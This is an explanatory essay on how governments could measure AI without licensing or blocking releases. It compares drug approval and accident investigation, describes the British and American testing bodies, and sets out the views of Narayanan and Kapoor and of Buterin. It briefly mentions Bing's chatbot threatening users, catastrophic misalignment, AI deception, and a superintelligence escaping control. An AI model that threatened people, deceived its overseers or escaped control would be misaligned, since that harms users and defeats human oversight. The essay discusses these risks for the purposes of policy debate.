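# Government measurement of AI without the power to block releases

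## What does it mean to measure AI without controlling its release?

Governments measure artificial intelligence (AI) when they test what AI systems can do, collect reports of what goes wrong with them, or survey who uses them and for what. A government's *measurement capacity* is the staff, computing power, access and legal means it has for this work. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early case for building this capacity in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They pointed out that officials manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic data, but learned about AI mostly by convening experts now and then, which was too slow.

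*Gating*, or pre-approval, means that a developer may not release a model until a public authority has approved it or the model has passed a required test. *Licensing* is the form of gating in which a developer needs a permit to build or release a model.

Some people who write about AI policy want governments to measure AI much more but not control its release. Others want more measurement because they expect governments to need release controls, or a complete stop, later. Whether the two groups want the same thing depends on what officials would measure, when, and what would happen next.

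### Capabilities, incidents and use

Testing capabilities requires the scarcest staff, people who can design a hard test, run it on expensive hardware and judge whether a poor score reflects the model or the test. They also need very sensitive knowledge to test for dangers to national security, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives as a reason for the state to do the work itself.

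How much access testers need depends on whether the model is already on sale. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test what any customer could buy, and said they were not seeking privileged access to companies' intellectual property. One of their examples was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. In 2019 it published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups.

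That approach cannot be used on models that a company has not released or uses only internally. To measure those, a government needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes a fairly light power: a quarterly survey of the leading laboratories under the Defense Production Act, an American statute that lets the president question companies about the country's industrial base. The laboratories would have to describe their most capable models, including internal ones, but would not have to hand them over, and the government could keep the answers confidential.

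Finding out what goes wrong takes less computing power but more legal backing. Companies, users and outside researchers see failures that officials do not. *Incident reporting* requires or invites them to tell an authority about harms, near misses or security failures. Without it, the record comes from the press. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the public AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports and so inherits the biases in what becomes news. A better system needs protection for whistleblowers, analysts to sort the reports, and some way to obtain a company's records when a report looks serious.

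*Adoption monitoring* is the regular measurement of who uses AI, for what, how intensively and with what effect on work. It is the kind of AI measurement closest to ordinary official statistics, and it needs statisticians, survey budgets, patience and good questions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but which estimated that use at only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A household survey can produce both numbers, but companies hold the finer detail, such as which tasks people give to a chatbot, and privacy law limits what they may share.

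### When a test becomes a gate

Any of these activities can exist with or without control over releases. Four questions tell the cases apart:

1. Must the developer submit the model, or information about it?
2. Does the examination happen before release?
3. Who sees the result?
4. What follows from a bad one?

A government controls the release of an AI model when the developer must submit it for testing before release and may not release it after a bad result or while the authority is still deciding. If any of these conditions is missing, the developer decides whether to release. A company that has to answer a quarterly survey loses some secrecy but can still release what it likes. A company that shows its model to government testers early may simply want free expert testing. However, if the law makes developers wait for a test to finish, the test blocks release until then, even where officials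 have no right to refuse.

Who sees the result matters because pressure can achieve some of what a ban would. A developer can ignore a finding that nobody else sees, but will find that harder once it reaches customers, journalists, or a government that buys a lot of software. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades published an audit showing that commercial systems for analysing faces worked unevenly across genders and skin types. Whittlestone and Clark recount that IBM, one of the companies named, responded by updating its systems.

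### Two cases outside AI

American drug approval gives the government about as much control over a product's release as any system does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The maker must submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The government then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer a hearing on whether it can be approved. Even before applying for approval, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a drug on people, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* explains.

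In 1938, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 patients, Congress passed the first law requiring evidence of a drug's safety before sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. Officials can also withdraw approval when new clinical evidence undermines the case for a drug's safety.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States but regulates nothing. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* presents this independence as necessary for objectivity, because the department writes and enforces safety rules and an accident may expose faults in them.

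The Board has strong powers to investigate but cannot make anyone act on what it finds. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* lets its staff enter a crash site, inspect any record related to the investigation and, since 2024, demand design data from manufacturers to run its own simulations. The Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and may refuse it, giving reasons, and the Board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Federal law also keeps the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be guarded with investigators.

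By the NTSB's count in August 2024, recipients had carried out 82 per cent of the more than 12,700 recommendations it had closed. That is a good record for a body that can only advise, though the figure leaves out recommendations still open, and the Board itself decides which responses are acceptable. Some of its best-known successes, such as automatic braking and signalling systems on railways, came when Congress turned its advice into law. In 2016 the Board had about 420 staff and relied heavily on engineers from the manufacturers and airlines it investigated. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes this arrangement as a standing risk to the Board's impartiality.

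In the United States, a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies aircraft designs before airlines may fly them. The Board's example therefore shows how a measuring body can work without a veto, but not how an industry fares when nobody has one.

### The British and American testing bodies

The two best-known government bodies that test AI models resemble the accident board more than the drug regulator, though unlike the board they cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and researches safeguards. The UK government wrote at the founding that the institute "is not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not certify any system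 as safe. In an early account of its methods, the institute said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose which ones to test by estimated risk.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can examine the models' underlying capabilities. According to the Commerce Department's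 *Super Intelligence* page, the centre was renamed CAISSI because a presidential order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. Neither body began with the power to block a release, though Executive Order 14409 and bills in Congress may change the American one's role.

| | Must the developer submit? | Before release? | Who sees the result? | What follows from a bad result? |
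|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Yes | Yes | The FDA and the maker | The drug stays off the market |
| NTSB | Yes, once there is an accident | No | The public | Advice, open to refusal |
| UK institute, as founded | No | Sometimes | Government and developers; the public in part | Nothing binding |
| CAISI, agreements of May 2026 | No | Often | Federal agencies and the developer; the public in part | Voluntary changes to the product |

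### Why open weights sharpen the question

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Many companies keep this file on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can alter the model or withdraw it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot take it back. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards, and the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend open models, agree that nobody can control their further spread.

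Timing therefore matters more than it does with drugs. If the FDA learns something alarming about a medicine, it can withdraw approval and pharmacies stop selling it. Testers who discover a danger in an open-weight model a month after release can warn people and help them prepare, but every copy still works. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed but could not recall.

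Open weights also make it easier for a government to test a model's capabilities, because officials can download the model without asking anyone. But the model's use is harder to track, since no company sees what people do with their own copies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that open models help outside researchers study risks, while a proprietary model may be easier to monitor in use.

### Halt, race and diffusion plans

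Three families of AI policy call for better measurement, though they disagree on much else. *Halt plans* would stop or cap the development of the most powerful AI, usually by international agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research, and use inspections to check compliance. Present AI applications would remain in use.

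*Race plans* aim first to keep one country or alliance ahead in AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein support measurement as a way to serve that aim. They argue that the nation with the best understanding of the most advanced systems will probably be best placed to deploy them widely. They want Congress to give NIST more money and the government to hire more AI experts.

*Diffusion plans* are based on the expectation that AI will have its effects through gradual adoption, as electricity did. They prioritise wide access and *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The leading text is the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who ask governments to monitor AI's use, risks and failures and to hire more technical experts. They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, bans on open weights and export controls on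 chips.

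## Why do the "AI as normal technology" authors want a better-informed state but no licensing?

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to know far more about AI than they do now, and would make companies disclose some of that information, but they oppose licensing. In their April 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they base both positions on the claim that most of AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, rather than while a laboratory is developing it.

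### Harm at the point of use

"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. It predicts that AI will transform the economy, but that this will take decades because a new method changes little until companies build products with it and workplaces reorganise around those products. Electricity barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only once they rearranged whole buildings around the production line.

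Using an AI system in practice also reveals faults that testing misses. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that somebody had already noticed, rather than predicting it before the prescription, when a prediction would be useful.

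A general-purpose model is even harder to judge in advance, because the same ability can be used for good or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends an employee a deceptive email to steal a password. The attacker may ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and later to write a persuasive message. Either request could come from a marketing department. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the answers, and that information is not available to the model or to anyone testing it before release. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences should come later, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

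Phishing supports their conclusion better than some other examples would. Whether an email is fraud depends on context, but context matters much less if testers find that a model can break into well-defended computer systems by itself. That finding is worth having before release, whoever the customers are.

"AI as Normal Technology" bases its discussion of policy on a 2017 law review article by Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who sort the ways of governing a new technology into four types. *Risk analysis* and *precaution* both act before any harm occurs, so they require somebody to identify the danger in advance, which Marchant and Stevens think is too difficult with AI. *Liability* makes the responsible party pay after the harm. It requires less foresight, but victims may be unable to prove what caused their injury, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from doing useful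 work. *Resilience*, which Narayanan and Kapoor choose as their main strategy, lets a government prepare even if nobody can predict the shock.

### Why they do not wait for experts to agree

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments are unlikely to get a settled answer from researchers on how dangerous AI is, because the two main camps picture different futures and disagree about what counts as evidence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, though the two later wrote a joint text with the *AI 2027* authors.

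Officials who face such disagreement often turn to expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. "AI as Normal Technology" rejects this method for AI catastrophes. A car insurer can work from a record of similar accidents, and a poker player from an exact model of the game. Forecasters of AI disaster have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are just as uncertain, so nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would raise or lower the risk.

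"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk. Catastrophic misalignment means that an advanced system acts against the intentions of its developers and users, with disastrous results. The paper calls this risk speculative because its true probability might be zero, and research could show whether it is. It compares the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war is different, because nothing we observe now can tell us whether one will break out in the next decade.

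If the risk from AI resembles the asteroid, a government should gather more evidence before it does anything drastic. However, astronomers knew which measurement would settle their question, and there is no agreed measurement for misalignment. "AI as Normal Technology" also says that evidence is unlikely to resolve differences in worldview about AI. This is consistent with wanting a better-informed government only if better evidence can help officials decide while experts still disagree.

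A compromise between the camps does not work either. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help a government monitor a superintelligence, but it would worsen the ordinary dangers of concentrated power. Spreading AI widely does the reverse. "AI as Normal Technology" concludes that governments should prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

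### What officials should learn, and what they should build

Reducing uncertainty is the first policy that passes this test. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on questions beyond what models can do, such as how criminals and hostile states actually use AI, because they find that strikingly little is known about them. They would also fund studies designed jointly by researchers with opposing views. They think officials should tell researchers what kind of evidence would help them, as several advisory bodies did when they asked how much risk open-weight models add to what already exists. They also want governments considering any AI policy to weigh how it would affect their own ability to gather evidence.

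The authors write that monitoring AI's use, risks and failures may need regulation. They call such rules "evidence-seeking policies" and cite Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), even though it criticises them. They also cite their own 2023 call for makers of generative AI to publish transparency reports, a 2020 presidential order on federal agencies' use of AI, and a change in copyright rules that gave security researchers more freedom.

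They then sort measures for resilience into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI became very hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, equitable labour markets | Still helpful |
| Preparing to make policy | Research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still helpful |
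| Preparing for harm | Early warning systems, adverse event reporting, defences against known risks, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Still helpful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators who may compete | Might make control harder |

"AI as Normal Technology" classes government expertise, early warning and adverse event reporting as "no regret" policies. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can support them for the same reasons as people who expect slow change, and the authors hope for consensus on them. The case for open releases and competing regulators depends on the authors' forecast being right. They acknowledge this and advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and become better prepared to change course. This advice is hardest to follow for open-weight releases because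 nobody can take them back.

None of the examples in these groups is government testing of models before release. Early warning systems and technical experts come closest, and either could involve testing, but the April 2025 essay mostly describes a state that gathers information from outside the laboratory.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts some kinds of approval. It cites the FDA's supervision of medical devices as one reason AI spreads slowly in dangerous fields, and says governments "can and must" regulate new uses with serious consequences as they appear. It also approves of how the authorities responded to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, by introducing circuit breakers that curb trading. Its forecast that society will have time to adapt therefore relies partly on regulators imposing approval requirements on particular products. It opposes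 such requirements for the general-purpose models underlying those products.

### Would licensing work?

Narayanan and Kapoor's first practical objection to licensing and other forms of nonproliferation is that they are hard to enforce. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. Well-funded companies and states can afford to train models, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule, and a government that wanted to stop them would need ever wider surveillance of computing and unprecedented international coordination.

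This is a good argument against trying to keep a capability from everyone else permanently, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only the newest models of the largest developers. Barnett's figures suggest that training those models still takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a government can find the few companies that own that many. Licensing those models would not prevent others from catching up, but it could delay the first release of a dangerous capability. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts and how defenders use the time.

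"AI as Normal Technology" also calls nonproliferation brittle. A country that has relied on keeping models scarce is badly prepared when somebody steals the weights, an adversary trains its own model, or the safeguards inside a licensed model fail. That is a reason not to rely on licences alone, but a country can use them alongside other defences. American drug and aviation safety regulators both require approval beforehand and carry out checks afterwards. In response, the paper argues that nonproliferation draws attention away from stronger defences elsewhere. This may well happen in a legislature with little time for AI, but the paper gives no example of it.

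Their third practical concern is market concentration. A licence costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one, so it tends to leave fewer suppliers. When thousands of products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outsiders would also have the deep access to advanced models that safety research requires. The concern is weaker if licences apply only to the few companies that already dominate the market, and much more serious if they also cover open-weight developers and university laboratories.

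### Freedom and disputed beliefs

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on grounds of legitimacy, and this objection would apply even if licensing worked perfectly. They hold that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence restricts what people can build, whereas funding better defences against AI risks does not. If the reason for the licence is a forecast of superintelligence, the restriction rests on a belief that many informed people do not share.

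They think the politics of AI already supports this. California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, united its opponents in a movement. Some were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars and advocates of progress. The authors report from their own experience that many of the scholars and advocates objected mainly to the government overstepping its authority. This personal testimony about one bill shows that some people care about justification, but it doesn't show that they are right to.

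A supporter of licensing can apply the same principle to inaction. If the state does nothing, the public bears a risk because developers believe their models are safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. Liberals usually reply that whoever uses coercion must justify it. But liberal states do stop people from imposing serious risks on others, and drug law keeps a medicine off the market before anyone has shown that it is harmful. The history of drug law still favors "AI as Normal Technology", because Congress required evidence of safety only after the poisonings that led to the 1938 law, when no reasonable person could still deny the danger.

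Read this way, the principle rules out licensing only until the evidence is strong enough to persuade reasonable sceptics, which makes the state's ability to collect evidence more important. But the principle leaves open who counts as reasonable. If any sizeable group of dissenting experts can block a restriction, an industry that can fund experts has a good chance of blocking it indefinitely.

The principle also has to allow for proposals in "AI as Normal Technology" that limit freedom to some extent. The essay supports compulsory transparency rules and adverse event reporting, and suggests taxing AI companies to support the arts and journalism. The defence must be that these measures limit freedom less than licensing would, and for reasons that do not depend on a forecast of superintelligence.

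### The reply to Derek Thompson

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's whole position, asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really was normal (Thompson, 2026). He accepted what they had written about slow effects on employment, but thought that the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and abilities that surprise even a model's developers, justified "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling dangerous products. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their reply, "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", the same month.

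They begin with a concession. Slow adoption by organisations limits what AI does to jobs, but an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. For misuse, their argument therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society has prepared. Since Thompson had not defined an extraordinary intervention, they supply three marks of one:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that officials anticipate rather than harm that has happened.
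2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that somebody else misuses.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention need not have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. This scale gives sensible results for the measures in dispute. A licensing law passed by Congress would have two of the three, since it would be precautionary and burden toolmakers but would have gone through ordinary lawmaking. A duty to report incidents has almost none of the features because it applies after harm has occurred.

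When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, there were rumours of an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily commit to evaluations before release. They put this "relatively low" on the scale and thought that, done well, it could help defenders by giving them more time to prepare. They do not explain the low placing, but the likely reason is that no company would lose the right to release its model. This is the closest either essay comes to endorsing government tests of unreleased models, and it is only qualified support for someone else's proposal. They are similarly relaxed about American export controls on chips, which they call modest but not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities scarce.

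"AI as Normal Technology" estimates that widely available models trail the most capable ones by at most a few months. If a few months of voluntary testing help defenders, a short compulsory hold on the most dangerous models would help them too, and companies could not opt out. The authors object that the hold would not stay short. To enforce nonproliferation seriously, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and it would need continuing authority over what companies may release. They ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

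Their precedents for this slippery slope are mixed. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version, which applied to people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, until court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back. Both efforts were scaled back, which does not fit well with a warning that such powers only grow. They also cite a case that does fit, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

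They cite a more recent example of worrying state control over an AI company, the Trump administration's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Rita Lin voided the blacklisting in August 2026. According to the research group MINT (2026), which summarised the press coverage, Lin found the government's justification "slim", and the memorandum containing all of it was dated after two of the three actions it was meant to support. A second designation was still before another court. The episode supports the authors' distrust of officials with power over AI developers. It also shows that a government can hurt a developer badly even without a licensing system, and that a court can stop it.

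### The missing state capacity

The most damaging admission in Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay is that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have "hobbled" the American state's capacity to carry out their own remedy, resilience. Resilience needs many bodies to act together. Legislators have to find money, agencies have to share information, and somebody has to warn schools, hospitals, power companies and small towns in time and help them repair their systems. Even where most people in the debate agree, as on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor could not point to any concrete federal action.

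Events that summer supported their argument. The administration had described Gold Eagle as a broad clearinghouse for coordinating the handling of software vulnerabilities. On 14 August, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the responsible agency recast it as a layer that sorts and deduplicates reports before they enter an existing system. A benchmark for "covered frontier models" also appeared to miss its 1 August deadline under Executive Order 14409.

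The authors think this kind of weakness explains the appeal of extraordinary measures. A president can act alone to restrict a few companies, and the public may be satisfied to see the burden fall on those who create the risk. The authors would still rather repair ordinary policymaking, and they predict that a government that fails to do so will be forced into harsher and less effective action.

Weak government capacity does not obviously favour their plan, because an agency that cannot set a benchmark on time would run both a licensing office and an early warning system badly. Delays in licensing would hold back harmless products, while delays in warnings would leave hospitals open to attack. Which is worse depends on how dangerous the models are, and the two sides disagreed about that from the start.

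### Can the evidence come too late?

All of this assumes that governments can learn in time. The dispute over that assumption began in earnest in 2024, when Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit heavily to a policy that addresses it. They proposed that researchers and officials first classify the risks, then study how much AI adds to each, classify the possible policies, and plan responses for different conditions.

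Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to make openly bigoted statements, but the model may still associate groups of people with different concepts in ways that take careful work to detect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

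They also note that in 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy later made similar appeals. They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to technology companies that the article did not disclose, although it later carried a general notice that some affiliations were missing. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article's standard of evidence is wrong. A more serious complaint is that its four milestones were too vague for anyone to say when they had been met. People can use such vague conditions to delay a decision indefinitely.

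Casper and colleagues criticize Narayanan and Kapoor as part of a diverse coalition that resists committing to policies without compelling evidence. They quote the pair's view that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, since there are no past data to calibrate it. But the two sides propose similar remedies, and both would make companies disclose more without waiting for proof of catastrophe. Casper and colleagues set out 15 regulatory goals meant to help governments find and study risks. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor adopted the term used in Casper and colleagues' paper and asked for transparency rules, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting.

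The remaining problem is the delay between learning of a danger and acting on it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point because he favours transparency laws first and binding rules later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. If such a law takes almost three years, stricter rules are unlikely to arrive within the one or two years that Amodei expects before AI becomes very powerful.

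Narayanan and Kapoor do not share that timetable, so they avoid the inconsistency. They can also reply that their programme calls for action now. A government can screen orders for synthetic DNA, fix vulnerable software and hire technical staff without first establishing how dangerous AI is, and these measures also help against attackers who do not use AI. This is a strong answer on misuse, provided that governments carry out the measures.

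The argument is less complete for a danger that could outpace every downstream defence. The authors think that hardened infrastructure and human control within institutions would also protect people from a misaligned system, and that deception by AI is an engineering problem which better AI will help to detect. If they are wrong, the fallback is their advice to be ready to change course, but they do not say what finding should trigger the change. Supporters of licensing could fairly ask them to specify one, since the authors ask those supporters to state where restrictions would end.

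Their recent work suggests what such a finding might be. In July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. His example was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit laboratory called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. It brings together Bommasani, first author of the 2024 article, and Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the normal technology essay. They still write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central", but they also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly, for early warning.

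They give AI agents long, open-ended research projects because they think that tests with easily checked answers overstate what agents can do. In the first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this in *at a glance* as early evidence from two case studies, and developers have released stronger models since. If a later trial showed agents carrying out AI research by themselves, it would meet the condition that Narayanan set for doubting the framework. That would also weaken the case for open releases and competing regulators, and governments would need their technical experts and early warning systems more.

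## What do defensive accelerationists ask of governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have time to strengthen its defences as AI spreads. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is less sure and wants people to build those defences sooner. He calls this idea *d/acc*, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he added the rules he would support if AI became very dangerous within about five years.

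"Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin favours tools that protect people over tools that help people attack, and he prefers protective tools that work without a central authority. An air filter meets both conditions. A police camera network may protect people, but it depends on a central authority.

### Why defence, and why not a central protector?

Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easier, he expects either repeated catastrophes or a ruler who offers protection and never gives up power. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered, with places where mountains and rivers shelter the people living there. He wants technology to make the world more like the mountains, where defence is easier.

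He distrusts central control because central authorities may cause the danger. His main example is Covid. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim remains disputed. The second is more relevant to government measurement, because the WHO's job was to understand the threat and it got an important fact wrong. A government AI testing office could make a similar mistake, and people would be slower to notice if nobody else could run the tests.

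Buterin also opposes slowing technology in general, because growth has done people much good and whoever secretly breaks a slowdown gets ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he doesn't think such restraint can last forever. He worries more about monopoly than delay. According to BeInCrypto, his 2023 essay said most people would rather see advanced AI delayed by a decade than controlled by a single group.

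### Who does the measuring?

Buterin wants a great deal of measurement, but mostly by people outside government. In January 2025 he did not ask any government to test AI models, collect reports of AI incidents or survey how people use AI.

His fullest example is an imagined pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have caught two earlier outbreaks. This time, prediction markets, where betting prices serve as forecasts, show a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. People download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect the new virus. Thousands of devices share their readings, using cryptography to hide individual data. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Because widespread air filtering has already slowed the virus, this is enough for each infected person to infect fewer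 than one other on average, and the outbreak dies away.

The state has a small part in Buterin's account, but probably not as small as he implies. No health ministry gives orders, but somebody has to sample the sewers, which public authorities usually run, and somebody has to pay for the open vaccines and cheap sensors. Buterin wants to fund such work through mechanisms that no official controls. In one of them, called deep funding, human jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of others.

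For computers, Buterin relies on *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its specification requires. This can show that encryption software is sound, but not whether a new language model would help somebody make a biological weapon. Prediction markets are also limited because traders can only bet on what they know, and laboratories keep much of the relevant information to themselves. Buterin's tools are therefore much better at detecting a virus or a software flaw than at determining what an unreleased AI model can do.

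Buterin does not reject compulsory testing on principle. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests before release for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, since it covered only the most powerful models. But he thought it was too closely fitted to the technology of the day. DeepSeek's V3 model came close to the best available for about $6 million, and costs were shifting from training to use in newer models. His objection is to the cost threshold, so a bill that selected models by what they can do might avoid it.

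### What if attackers have the advantage?

In some fields attack looks much easier than defence. An engineered virus could spread before anyone has a vaccine, and a hacker needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the balance between attackers and defenders as the main question about misuse.

Buterin agrees that the balance varies, but he thinks people can change it through what they choose to build. His best example is air filtering, which works against viruses that nobody has identified yet. He told an audience in Singapore in 2026 that AI's growing ability to find software flaws makes higher security standards both possible and necessary, according to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026). This answer is weaker because, although the owner of a new program can check it before anyone uses it, a hospital with 15-year-old equipment may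 have no way to install the repair.

In 2023 he also noted that smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer were problems that one generation of technology caused and the next helped to fix. But people lived with those problems for years while they worked on solutions, and a superintelligent system that escaped control might not leave time for a second attempt.

Buterin found a related criticism from AI safety researchers the most compelling reply to his first essay. They said that half a century would be enough to build good defences, but that AI as capable as people might be three years away and superintelligence only three years after that. In that case, somebody would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin conceded that his first essay offered no specific way to do this, and he proposed two in 2025.

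### Making someone pay

His first choice is liability, which requires no permission before release and does not depend on what today's models cost or look like.

Buterin would first make users liable for harm, because they decide exactly what the AI does, while the link between how developers build a model and how people use it is often unclear. Users who have to pay for harm will prefer AI that follows their instructions closely, and he thinks such tools are less likely to go rogue than autonomous systems. User liability also gives developers less reason to keep their models closed, check every customer's identity or cut off whole countries.

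The obvious problem with holding users liable is that many could not pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin thinks people can overstate this, since the average customer of an AI company has money and will want a product that doesn't lead to lawsuits. Still, he accepts that somebody with resources must have a reason to be careful, so he would also allow claims against deployers, who offer a model as a service, and developers, who build it. Both have a lot of influence over how safe it is.

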